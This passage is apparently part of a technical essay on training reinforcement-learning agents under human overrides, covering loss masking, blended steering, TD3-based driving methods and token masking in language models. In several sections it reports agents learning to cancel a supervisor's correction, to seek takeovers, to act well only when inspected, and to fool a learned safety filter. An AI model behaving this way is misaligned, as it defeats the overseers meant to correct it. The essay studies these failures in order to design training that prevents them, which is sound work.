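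Finally, the agent can cancel the correction completely only if its steering range is wide enough. If the person's weight were 0.8, the agent would have to command −2.2 to do so. Its limit is −1, which would leave the car steering at 0.44.

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to this arrangement but lacks one of the conditions. Two language models act as the supervisor. One reviews recordings of the agent and the other writes a simple control program, whose output the system adds to the agent's action. The critic learns from the sum, but the policy loss evaluates only the agent's own action, so training draws that action towards the best total instead of making it offset the supervisor's part. Ma and colleagues report no cancellation. In a task where an underpowered car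 has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the policy kept the supervisor's rocking strategy after the help ended.

Other designs deliberately send the training signal through the correction. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites Gros and colleagues (2020), who argue that policy-gradient methods need to include a safety filter's correction in the gradient for stable learning. That makes sense for a filter that stays in place after training. If the correction came from a person's share of the steering instead, including it in the gradient would meet one of the conditions for cancellation.

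### Which routes a binary mask closes

With the mask, neither score changes on the overridden step, and the probability of right stays at 20 per cent. The reward, the penalty and the choice of action no longer matter, so the mask closes both routes that involve crediting an action on that step. (In a neural network, updates from other states can still shift this probability, because all states share the same parameters.)

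Unless an imitation loss or another part of the learning rule uses the person's right turn, the policy also learns nothing from it and still steers into the obstacle four times out of five.

For blended control, the surest remedy is a hard switch, since the agent can't offset the person's command when its own has no effect. If the designer keeps the blend, a binary mask prevents the agent from learning to cancel the person's command only if the flag is 1 on every step where the person has any weight. Training then discards steps that the agent partly steered. A flag that switches on only when the person's weight exceeds 0.5 would miss the example above, where the weight is exactly 0.5. A partial mask of $1 - w$ doesn't prevent this either. In the example, it halves each update but leaves its direction unchanged, so the agent still approaches −0.4, but more slowly.

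### Observed cases

Few reports describe agents learning to rely on a human supervisor, and even fewer describe agents opposing one. Documented cases of a learning agent cancelling a person's input under blended control are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with an automated supervisor.

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) gives the clearest case with a real person. A person sat at a steering wheel and took over a simulated car whenever it got into danger. The agent received no reward from the environment. Its critic learned from the takeovers to rate the person's actions above the ones the person had rejected, and an unmasked policy loss trained the agent to choose highly rated actions. The full method also penalised the agent for causing takeovers, and its agents reached their destination in 83 per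 cent of unsupervised test drives. Without this penalty, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road, where the person had to take over, and it completed none of its test drives.

Li and colleagues explain that the critic estimates the value of the mixed policy, so it gives a high value to states in which the person is about to take over. The agent learns the same wrong goal as in route two, but probably through a different mechanism. On overridden steps, their training directly lowers the critic's rating of the rejected action. The agent's attraction to takeovers more likely came from the steps before them, when it was still in control and a mask would have had no effect. The researchers ran this comparison only once, with one person. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which describes a similar driving system, warns of "excessive dependence on human" control if nothing limits takeovers, and cites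 Li and colleagues among others.

The best evidence for opposition is a toy problem in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021). The paper calls an incentive to counter a supervisor's changes in the same step, as in route three, an "adversarial policy incentive". In the toy problem, an agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and both versions have a loophole that earns an extra point. Before the real task, a supervisor checks what the policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would use the loophole, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

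One of the algorithms, an evolution strategy, tries whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. It learned to complete the task without the loophole in simulation and to use the loophole in reality, where it earned 3 points instead of 2. Q-learning, which learns the value of executed actions, used the loophole in both places, and the supervisor kept stopping it. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. The environment has only three states and the supervisor follows a fixed rule, so the test shows that reward maximisation can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would do so with human supervisors. Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter for dangerous actions.

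An agent can also come to depend on its supervisor even when credit is assigned correctly. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained behind a shield learned only from the actions that were carried out and received no information about the blocked ones. When the researchers removed the shield, these agents performed worse and broke the safety rules more often than agents trained without one.

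A masked loss has the same gap. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their drone policy with the mask and no imitation loss. It did acceptably while a simulated expert stood by, but when it flew alone it collided in 42 per cent of tests, compared with 22.5 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute the higher rate to the masked loss, which gave the policy no training in the states where the expert usually took over.

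## Deriving the mask from the policy gradient

Wang and colleagues derived the factor $1 - g_t$ for their drone by replacing the agent's policy in the ordinary policy gradient with the mixed policy that had produced the data. The resulting formula contained a factor close to $1 - g_t$, and they regarded the final mask as an approximation. The mask is exact on average if the person reacts to what the drone is doing, but not if the person inspects each proposed command and vetoes some.

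### The gradient of the mixed policy

Let $G(s)$ be the probability that the person takes over in state $s$, and let $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the person, once in control, picks action $a$. Wang and colleagues assume that the person decides afresh at every step, so the flag $g_t$ is like a coin that lands on 1 with probability $G(s_t)$. The executed action then follows the mixed policy:

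$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = G(s)\,\pi_h(a \mid s) + (1 - G(s))\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Because the mixed policy produced the data, Wang and colleagues put it into the loss in place of the agent's policy:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\Bigl[\sum_t A_t \log \pi_{\text{mix}}(a_t^{\text{exec}} \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many flights, and the advantage $A_t$ comes from rewards that already include the override penalty.

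Training can change only the agent's part of the mixture. The person's choices and the gate don't contain $\theta$, so the derivative of $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is $(1 - G)$ times the derivative of $\pi_\theta$. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, which gives

$$\nabla \log \pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \frac{(1 - G(s))\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s)} = K(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

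$$\text{with}\qquad K(s,a) = (1 - G(s))\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s)}$$

This is the ordinary gradient with one extra factor, $K$, which lies between 0 and 1. If the person always takes over in some state, $G = 1$ and $K = 0$, so the policy receives no gradient there. If the person never takes over, $K = 1$ and the usual formula applies. Wang and colleagues therefore call $K$ a mask.

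For intermediate values, take the car from the earlier examples, whose policy steers right, past the obstacle, with probability 0.2. Suppose the person takes over half the time and always steers right. In 100 passes the person steers right 50 times, the agent steers right 10 times and the agent steers left 40 times. The formula gives

$$K(\text{right}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad K(\text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8} = 1$$

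$K$ is the probability that the agent chose the executed action, given the state and the action. The agent chose 10 of the 60 right turns, so $K$ is 1/6 for a right turn. A left turn can only have come from the agent, so it keeps its full weight.

### Replacing K with the override flag

To calculate $K$, a designer would have to know how likely the person was to take over in each state and how the person would then steer. Nobody knows this for a real operator, but the log shows who was in control. Wang and colleagues therefore replace $K(s_t, a_t)$ with $1 - g_t$, which removes the overridden steps from the sum:

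$$L_{\text{masked}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\Bigl[\sum_{t:\,g_t = 0} A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

They add that the error is small where $G$ is close to 0 or 1 and may be large elsewhere, but that it was acceptable in their experiments.

In practice they trained the drone with PPO. In simulation, each round of training went through the same 10,000 frames 20 times. After the first few updates the policy is no longer quite the one that flew the drone, so PPO replaces the log-probability with the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Wang and colleagues use the version of PPO that also penalises large changes:

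$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t:\,g_t = 0} \Bigl( A_t\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr) \Bigr)\Bigr]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The denominator is the old policy's probability, not the mixed policy's. This is correct on unmasked steps because the probability that the human leaves the policy in control cancels between the numerator and denominator.

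The mask also removes the KL penalty on overridden steps, so nothing in this loss stops updates from other states from changing the policy's behaviour in the states where the person was flying. The full method adds an imitation loss on those steps. The sign of that loss is correct in the PPO formula in the paper's supplement but reversed in the main text, where minimising it would push the policy away from the person's action.

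### Why the flag gives the exact gradient

Wang and colleagues were more cautious than they needed to be. The argument in this part and the next is not in their paper, but it starts from their assumption that the gate depends only on the state.

Among the 60 right turns in the example, $1 - g$ equals 1 on ten and 0 on fifty, so its average is 1/6, which is the value of $K$. Suppose that steering right earns a reward of 1, steering left ends the drive with a reward of 0, and the critic's estimate is 0. Each right turn that enters the loss then raises the score for right by its weight times 0.8, and the left turns contribute nothing because their reward is 0.

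- The mask counts ten right turns at full weight, which makes $10 \times 0.8 = 8$ per 100 steps.
- The factor $K$ counts all sixty at one sixth, which makes $60 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.8 = 8$.
- If $p$ is the probability that the policy steers right, the average reward is $0.5 + 0.5p$. Its slope with respect to the score is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ per step, or again 8 per 100.

The general proof treats the flag as part of the recorded trajectory. With a gate that sees only the state, the probability of one recorded step is

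$$\bigl[G(s_t)\,\pi_h(a_t^{\text{exec}} \mid s_t)\bigr]^{g_t}\,\bigl[(1 - G(s_t))\,\pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{exec}} \mid s_t)\bigr]^{1 - g_t}$$

The exponents select the first bracket on overridden steps and the second on autonomous ones. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ eliminates every term without $\theta$, leaving exactly $(1 - g_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$.

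The two weights can still differ widely on a single step. For an executed right turn, $K$ is 1/6 while $1 - g$ is either 0 or 1. These differences average out over many steps, so they add variance to the gradient but no bias. They also shrink when the person and the agent rarely choose the same action, because we can then tell from the action who chose it.

The flag has an advantage over $K$ when the designer penalises overrides. With the penalty of 5, each of the person's right turns has a return of −4. If the program multiplies the recorded returns by $K$, these fifty turns contribute $50 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times (-4) \times 0.8$, or about −26.7, and the agent's ten contribute about 1.3. The total is −25.3, so the update makes the correct turn less likely. The true value is still 8, because in this example the person overrides the agent half the time whatever it proposes, so the penalty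 for that step doesn't depend on the policy. The mask also gives 8. A better critic wouldn't correct the total for $K$ here, because subtracting the same estimate from all 100 returns leaves it unchanged.

A similar problem arises when the person keeps control for several steps. After the person turns right, the person keeps driving, while after the agent turns right, the agent usually keeps driving. Weighting by $K$ would credit the agent's right turn with some of the person's later driving. The mask credits it only with what followed when the agent made the turn.

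The proof still holds if the gate depends on more than the current state. The person may remember the whole drive, see things the camera misses, or hold on to the controls for a while. But, given everything recorded so far, neither the takeover nor the person's action may depend on the command the agent is proposing at that moment. The gate must not depend directly on the policy's parameters $\theta$ either, as it would if software took over whenever the policy's probabilities showed high uncertainty. Control must also switch completely between the agent and the person, because under blended control the executed action depends on $\theta$ even while the person is steering.

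Wang and colleagues' simulation meets these conditions. Real operators supervised an unfinished policy by keyboard for 50,000 frames, and the researchers trained a model to predict when the operators would intervene. The model's inputs were the drone's tilt, its velocity and the ten nearest obstacles, but not the command the policy had just proposed. The errors that Wang and colleagues found acceptable were therefore probably just noise. The simulated expert prevented about 95 per cent of collisions, and the researchers discarded the episodes in which the drone still crashed, so that the agent would learn only from interventions. Discarding them introduced a bias that a mask can't correct, because whether an episode ends in a crash depends on the agent's actions.

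### When the person vetoes a proposal

Suppose instead that the car displays its next command, and the person either lets it through or replaces it. The probability of an override is then $G(s, a)$, which depends on the proposed action as well as the state. Because the proposal influences the person's decision either way, the probability of every recorded step contains $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and the gradient contains $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ even on overridden steps.

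If the objective is the reward the car earns with its supervisor present, the exact rule therefore credits each proposal with whatever followed, even if the person replaced it. In the previous section's example, the person corrects every left turn, so both proposals are equally good by this measure and the average update is zero. Masking the overridden steps changes the objective by giving every rejected proposal an advantage of zero, as though the outcome had exactly matched the critic's estimate.

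The update now depends on that estimate. If the person vetoes every left turn and no right turns, each pass ends with a reward of 1, and only the agent's 20 right turns per 100 passes remain in the masked loss.

| Critic's estimate | Masked update to the score for right, per 100 steps | Exact update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 \times 1 \times 0.8 = +16$ | 0 |
| 1 | $20 \times 0 \times 0.8 = 0$ | 0 |
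| 2 | $20 \times (-1) \times 0.8 = -16$ | 0 |

A critic that is too optimistic thus drives the policy towards the turn the person keeps rejecting. Ordinarily, a designer can subtract any estimate that depends only on the state without changing the average update, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and the derivative of 1 is zero. After masking, the sum runs only over the actions the person let through:

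$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1 - g)\,V(s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr] = V(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\bigl(1 - G(s,a)\bigr)$$

The sum on the right is the probability that the agent keeps control, which changes with $\theta$. Subtracting $V(s)$ in the loss therefore pushes the policy towards being overridden when the estimate is positive and away from it when the estimate is negative. If the gate depends only on the state, $1 - G$ is the same for every action and the whole expression is zero.

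A changed objective can still be useful. Suppose the person vetoes only half of the left turns, and the others end with a reward of 0. An accurate critic estimates 0.6. The exact update is then 8 per 100 steps, the masked update is 11.2, and the update suited to a car driving alone is 16. Masking therefore moves the policy faster than the exact update towards what it will need without a supervisor. But the masked update uses the critic's estimate, so the result depends on how accurate that estimate is.

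Supervisors who take over with a switch or a steering wheel are probably closer to the gate that depends on the state. The drone's policy issued ten commands a second, too many to judge one by one, so an operator would react to the movement they produced. *Q-OIL*'s finding that people step in when progress has stalled, whatever the quality of the current action, is also consistent with this. Shields are vetoes by design, as are interfaces that show an operator a plan and ask for approval. For both, calculating the exact gradient requires logging the rejected proposals.

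### The same mask for a language model as supervisor

The derivation does not require a human supervisor. Ma and colleagues repeat it for GuidedSAC, their system in which language models supervise the agent. They start from the same mixture, with a state-dependent gate and a fixed intervention policy in place of the person, and get the same factor $K$. They then consider a gate that is either 0 or 1 in each state. In that case $K$ is also 0 or 1, and the mask follows without the replacement that worried Wang and colleagues.

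The analysis cites Wang and colleagues and closely follows their argument, so it confirms the algebra more than it adds independent support. It also covers only part of GuidedSAC. In four small tasks, such as blackjack and a taxi moving on a grid, the program written by the language model replaces the agent's action, so it is fair to treat the intervention policy as fixed. In the hill-climbing and walking tasks, the executed action is the sum of the program's output and the agent's. That sum depends on $\theta$, so the derivation can't set the derivative of the intervention policy to zero, and the mask would discard part of the gradient.

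The gate fits the conditions well. The decision to help is based on past recordings and holds for a fixed number of steps, usually 1,000 or 2,000, so it can't depend on the current proposal.

The mask removes the learning signal from exactly the steps where the supervisor demonstrates something, so Ma and colleagues consider policy-gradient methods less suitable for learning from such guidance. They instead built GuidedSAC on soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm whose critic can learn directly from the supervisor's actions.

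### Tests with and without the mask

Wang and colleagues did not train a version of their drone policy without the mask, so we can't tell from their results how much the mask contributed. Direct comparisons come from work on language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. If another program inserts tokens into the text, the designer has to decide whether the policy loss should include them.

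*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. When the model writes a query, the software searches a copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages into the text, up to 500 tokens. The model can search several times before it answers, and it earns a reward if its answer exactly matches the correct one. The paper used the more common version of PPO, which limits the probability ratio instead of relying on a KL penalty alone. It summed the loss only over tokens the model had written and divided by the number of those tokens. Without this mask, a correct answer would also make the model more likely to write out the Wikipedia passages it had received, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to, which is the same mistake as crediting the executed action.

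Jin and colleagues compared training with and without the mask on two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Across seven sets of questions, the larger model averaged 43.1 per cent with the mask and 34.3 per cent without it. The smaller model averaged 30.3 per cent with the mask and 26.2 per cent without it. They describe the masked version as consistently better, although the smaller model did slightly worse with the mask on two of the seven sets. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains with a simulated search engine, also found that the mask improved results with another model, but by a smaller amount.

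Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, found the opposite. Their model solves mathematical problems, and a small second network, the controller, steers it towards different lines of reasoning. At the end of a sentence, if the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, the controller picks a connecting word such as "Wait", "Because" or "However" and raises its probability to about one half. The model then draws its next token from the altered probabilities. The standard method includes these positions in the policy loss. When Yang and colleagues masked them, the chance that a single answer was correct (pass@1) fell from 65.6 to 63.8 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct (pass@16) fell from 80.6 to 80.0 per cent.

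| Tokens in question | Model | Measure | Masked | Unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5-7B | exact answers, average | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5-3B | exact answers, average | 30.3% | 26.2% |
| Simulated search results | LLaMA-3.2-3B | average score | 36.1% | 34.5% |
| Steered positions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | pass@1 | 63.8% | 65.6% |
| Steered positions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | pass@16 | 80.0% | 80.6% |

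The differences in the last two rows are small. On 500 test problems, a difference of 0.6 percentage points amounts to three problems, and Yang and colleagues report one figure per variant, without a range over repeated training runs. Even the masked version beat training without a controller, which scored 62.1 and 79.4 per cent.

If the contrast is real, the kind of inserted text probably explains much of it. A model that answers questions never has to write an encyclopaedia article, so training it on the passages only adds noise. *R1-Searcher* (2025) gives this as its reason for masking them. But the model should learn to write a connecting word such as "Because" by itself at the right moment. When the inserted word leads to a correct solution, including it in the loss is a weak form of imitation, much as crediting the person's right turn was when the advantage was positive.

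Many of the tokens that Yang and colleagues masked were also the model's own. Suppose a word had a probability of 0.1 and the controller raises it to 0.5. This is equivalent to inserting the word in four cases out of nine and letting the model choose in the other five. If the promoted word appears, the chance that the model chose it is $K = 1/9$. Any other word must have come from the model, so $K = 1$. Yang and colleagues' mask gives all these positions a weight of zero, whether or not the promoted word appeared, while the unmasked loss gives them all a weight of one. Neither matches the weights from the derivation. The derivation also doesn't strictly apply here, because the gate depends on $\theta$. The controller acts when the model is uncertain and sets its boost from the model's own probabilities.

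Masking also gave the remaining tokens slightly more weight, because the loss averages over only the unmasked tokens in each answer. Yang and colleagues point out that their comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of removing the steered positions.

A more precise rule for language models is to decide whether to mask a token by which program sampled it, regardless of where its content came from. *R-Search* (2025) follows this rule. It masks retrieved documents but trains on the passage where the model writes down the evidence it found in them, because the model sampled that passage.

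None of these experiments involves a human override. A retrieved passage doesn't replace anything the model proposed, and no one inserts it because the model was about to make a mistake. The controller's connecting words are suggestions that the model often doesn't follow, and training doesn't penalize them. A simulator like Wang and colleagues' would allow a much closer test, because the simulated expert's gate and actions are both known. Researchers could calculate $K$ and train the same drone with $K$, with $1 - g$ and with no mask.

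## Masking when the agent learns from stored experience

In PPO, the policy loss contains the probability of the recorded action, so it can credit the policy with a turn that a person made. The off-policy algorithm in Wu and colleagues' driving simulator, TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), has no such term. Its policy outputs a single steering angle for each state, $\mu_\theta(s)$, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the critic's estimate for that angle:

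$$L_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = -Q\bigl(s_t, \mu_\theta(s_t)\bigr)$$

Because the recorded action doesn't appear in this loss, the on-policy argument for the mask doesn't apply. Some off-policy methods use a mask anyway. A different argument for it is that, in the states where people take over, the critic often has no data on the action the policy would choose.

The critic learns from every executed action, including the person's:

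$$L_{\text{critic}} = \bigl(Q(s_t, a_t^{\text{exec}}) - y_t\bigr)^2, \qquad y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q'\bigl(s_{t+1}, \mu'(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

$Q'$ and $\mu'$ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the policy, which keep the target $y_t$ steady. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target, because training a policy to raise the critic's estimate also moves it towards actions whose value the critic overestimates.

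The critic's target uses the policy's next action even if the person was still steering at the next step. The critic therefore estimates how well the car would do if the policy drove alone from that step on. This is the right quantity to estimate for a car that will later have no supervisor, but it makes the target depend on the critic's estimate for an action the car may never have taken.

### The proposal that nobody tries

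In the earlier lorry example, holding straight has a true return of −18.4 and steering left has a return of 10. Suppose the critic has learned the 10 correctly from the person's corrections but has no data for holding straight, and happens to estimate its return at 12. The policy loss then favours holding straight. On the next drive the policy proposes holding straight, the person turns left, and the replay buffer gains another record of a successful left turn. The estimate for steering left stays at 10, and nothing lowers the estimate of 12 for holding straight.

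Without a supervisor, the car would hit the lorry and the critic would lower its estimate. The override prevents the crash, so the critic doesn't get that correction. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of recordings, has the same problem for every action missing from the recordings. With overrides, the outcomes are missing exactly where the policy proposes its worst actions.

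The error also spreads to earlier steps. One step before the lorry state, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$, while the correct value for a car driving alone would be $1 + 0.9 \times (-18.4)$, or about −15.6. The critic therefore overvalues driving towards the lorry, and the policy learns from that estimate on steps where it was in control. TD3's second critic helps only if its estimate for holding straight is lower.

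The problem is worst when the supervisor intervenes immediately. In *Q-OIL*, supervisors usually waited until progress had stalled, so the robot carried out its unsuccessful movements and the critic could learn from them. TD3 also adds random noise to the policy's actions, so the robot tries nearby alternatives. But the stored experience still doesn't include the disasters that the supervisor is there to prevent.

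Multiplying the policy loss by $1 - g_t$ keeps the policy from following the critic's guess on overridden records, but it doesn't correct the guess or the inflated target for the step before. The mask also has a drawback that doesn't arise with PPO, which discards its data after a few updates. A replay buffer may keep a record for hundreds of episodes, while the record's flag applies to the policy as it was when the record was made. Suppose the policy proposed holding straight in some state in episode 10 and the human overrode it. By episode 300, the policy may propose a gentle left turn in that state, and the critic may estimate the value of that turn well because it has trained on similar turns from other drives. The old flag still prevents the policy from using that estimate when it trains on the record.

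### Two versions of the Hug-DRL loss

Wu and colleagues call their method Hug-DRL, for human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning. It leaves the critic's loss as above and adds an imitation loss to the policy's. In the notation used here, their equation 8 is

$$L(\theta) = -Q\bigl(s_t, a_t^{\text{exec}}\bigr) + g_t\,\omega\,\bigl(a_t^{\text{exec}} - \mu_\theta(s_t)\bigr)^2$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the imitation. The first term evaluates the executed action instead of the policy's. On an overridden step, that is the person's action, a stored number that doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the term has no gradient. Only the imitation loss is left, and equation 8 acts as a mask without containing one. On an autonomous step, the executed action has to mean the current policy's output, because a stored number there would leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

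Two equations later, the article gives the gradient that training is supposed to follow. It corresponds to a different loss:

$$L(\theta) = -Q\bigl(s_t, \mu_\theta(s_t)\bigr) + g_t\,\omega\,\bigl(a_t^{\text{exec}} - \mu_\theta(s_t)\bigr)^2$$

In this version, the critic evaluates the policy's own action on every record, including overridden ones, so there is no mask. This fits the surrounding text, according to which the method gives weight to human guidance "without fully discarding the agent's autonomous learning". The text also contains a criticism of competing methods that block the value gradient whenever a person is steering. The algorithm listing in Wu and colleagues' preprint also keeps the value gradient on every record, so the experiments very likely ran without a mask.

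The two versions can train different policies. Suppose the policy holds straight, the person steers 15 degrees left, and the critic's estimate falls with the squared distance from straight ahead. With the mask, only the imitation loss acts, and the policy moves to 15 degrees. Without it, the value term pulls the policy back towards straight. If both terms are equally strong, the policy settles at 7.5 degrees, and if the imitation term is four times as strong, it settles at 12. A compromise makes sense if good evidence supports the critic's estimate. But if the higher estimate for straight ahead is untested, as in the lorry example, a car steering only 7.5 degrees may still hit the corner of the lorry.

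### Letting the critic judge the correction

Earlier methods fixed $\omega$ by hand. Hug-DRL computes it for each overridden record from the critic's estimates for the two actions:

$$\omega = \lambda^k \Bigl(\max\bigl[\exp\bigl(Q(s_t, a_t^{h}) - Q(s_t, \mu_\theta(s_t))\bigr),\, 1\bigr] - 1\Bigr)$$

If the critic rates the person's action 1 point above the policy's, the bracket is $e - 1$, or about 1.72. If the difference is 0.1, the bracket is about 0.11. If the critic rates the policy's action higher, the bracket is zero and the policy doesn't imitate the person. The gradient computation treats $\omega$ as a constant, so the policy can't reduce its loss by changing the weight.

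The factor $\lambda^k$, where $k$ is the episode number and $\lambda$ is slightly below 1, makes the imitation fade as the policy matures. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the factor would fall to 0.37 after 100 episodes and to 0.007 by the end of a 500-episode run. The agent would then imitate human corrections made late in training only weakly.

Wu and colleagues designed the weight to filter out bad corrections, so that less skilled people can supervise. But the weight depends on the critic being right about both actions, and the critic is most likely to be wrong about a proposed action that was never tried. If it estimates 12 for holding straight and 10 for the person's left turn, the weight is zero, while the value term, which has no mask, pulls the policy towards holding straight. When the critic wrongly ranks the actions this way, its error also turns off the method's protection against that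 error.

The exponential also makes the weight sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, a difference of 1 point would become 10 and the weight would rise from 1.72 to about 22,000. The printed formula has no upper limit, so a designer who moves it to another task would have to rescale the rewards or cap the weight.

### What the driving experiments found

Wu and colleagues recruited 40 people across all their experiments, but only ten took part in the main comparison of methods. Each supervised one training run with each of three methods, in the intermittent mode and without knowing which method was running. Ten more runs, using TD3, had no human guidance. All the policies had first learned by imitation, to speed up the start of training.

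Besides Hug-DRL, the comparison included two methods adapted from earlier work. IA-RL (intervention-aided reinforcement learning) is an off-policy version of the approach Wang and colleagues used for their drone. It masks the value term on overridden records and uses an imitation term with a fixed weight. HI-RL (human intervention reinforcement learning) leaves the policy loss unchanged, so the person's actions affect only the critic.

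The gains in the table are improvements in reward over unguided TD3. Episode length is the average number of steps before the car finished or crashed, and longer is better.

| Method | Value term on overridden records | Imitation loss | Gain, preprint | Gain, article | Episode length, article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | kept | weight set by critic | 31.9% | 34.4% | 93.1 |
| IA-RL | masked | fixed weight | 14.2% | 10.1% | 83.2 |
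| HI-RL | kept | none | 7.1% | 20.9% | 75.8 |
| TD3 alone | no overrides | none | – | – | 44.3 |

Hug-DRL earns the highest reward in both the preprint and the article. In the preprint, IA-RL, which changes the policy loss in the older way, earns more than HI-RL, which leaves the loss unchanged, but the order is reversed in the article. The article's discussion still ranks IA-RL second and HI-RL last, and attributes this to IA-RL's imitation loss. That ranking matches the article's episode lengths but not its rewards. In both versions, reward and episode length rank the two methods in opposite orders. Swapped labels could produce this pattern, but neither version mentions a correction.

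Chance could also explain much of the difference. Averaged over all of training, the reward in the article was −0.65 for Hug-DRL, −0.81 for HI-RL, −0.95 for IA-RL and −1.14 for TD3 alone. The standard deviation across participants was about 0.43 for HI-RL and 0.46 for IA-RL, so with ten runs each, the 0.14 gap between them means little. Hug-DRL's lead over HI-RL in reward isn't much more certain, although its lead in episode length is large compared with the variation between runs.

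These figures don't consistently support adding a mask and a fixed imitation loss to the policy's training. They aren't evidence against the mask either, because no two methods differ only in the mask. Hug-DRL and IA-RL also differ in how they set the imitation weight, and IA-RL and HI-RL also differ in whether they imitate at all.

A penalty for overrides complicates the comparison further. According to the article, IA-RL and HI-RL also penalised the agent when a person intervened, but the preprint doesn't mention this, and the article's own overview of its experiments lists no such change to the reward for these runs. The override penalty that the article defines for other experiments subtracts 10 points on the first overridden step, where the stored action is the person's. If the same penalty applied here, the critic would rate the person's correct turn 10 points too low. In IA-RL, the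 imitation loss would still pull the policy towards the correction, but HI-RL would have nothing to counteract the low rating.

A second experiment is better evidence for changing the policy loss. Fifteen new participants helped fine-tune an agent that could already drive. They supervised ten episodes with each method, and the agent then drove 20 more without help. Rewards here are relative to the level the agent had reached before fine-tuning. While people were helping, all three methods scored between 1.02 and 1.06. Afterwards, Hug-DRL scored 0.92, IA-RL 0.76 and HI-RL 0.19, so HI-RL had lost most of its improvement.

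Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to how the policy learns from the critic. The value gradient depends only on the slope of the critic's estimate at the policy's own action. Suppose a trained policy steers straight ahead, where the critic's estimate has a small peak, and the person's corrections create a higher peak at 15 degrees left. The slope at straight ahead is still zero, so the policy keeps steering straight. An imitation loss moves the policy across the dip between the two peaks, and the value gradient can then move it toward the higher one. Wu and colleagues say this problem is less common when training from scratch, because the critic's estimates are still changing everywhere.

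Both methods that kept their improvement had an imitation loss, but only one had a mask. The experiment therefore supports teaching the policy directly from the person's action, but provides little evidence about the value term. The gap between Hug-DRL and IA-RL was small compared with the variation among participants.

The researchers tested the trained policies in five driving scenarios that weren't part of training. Hug-DRL completed every test, TD3 without human guidance completed 84.6 per cent, HI-RL 76.9 per cent and IA-RL 65.3 per cent. These percentages fit 26 test drives per method, which would mean HI-RL and IA-RL were three drives apart. Both did worse than TD3 without guidance. Wu and colleagues suggest that poor human actions may have disturbed the training data, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

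### Telling the critic what the person rejected

An override is itself evidence against the proposal, even though the proposal never reached the road. Some methods give that evidence to the critic directly. One is HACO (human-AI copilot optimization), the driving method by Li, Peng and Zhou whose agents sought out takeovers when training didn't penalise them. On overridden steps, HACO adds a loss of this form:

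$$L_{\text{rank}} = g_t\,\bigl[\,Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, a_t^{h})\,\bigr]$$

Here $a_t$ is the rejected proposal. Minimising the loss lowers the critic's estimate for the proposal and raises its estimate for the person's action. In the lorry example, the estimate of 12 for holding straight falls a little with every correction, until the left turn has the higher estimate. The agent thus learns from the person's interventions what it would otherwise have learned from crashing.

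Proxy value propagation, which Peng, Mo and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the open-ended ranking with fixed targets of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the rejected proposal:

$$L_{\text{proxy}} = g_t\,\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s_t, a_t^{h}) - 1\bigr)^2 + \bigl(Q(s_t, a_t) + 1\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

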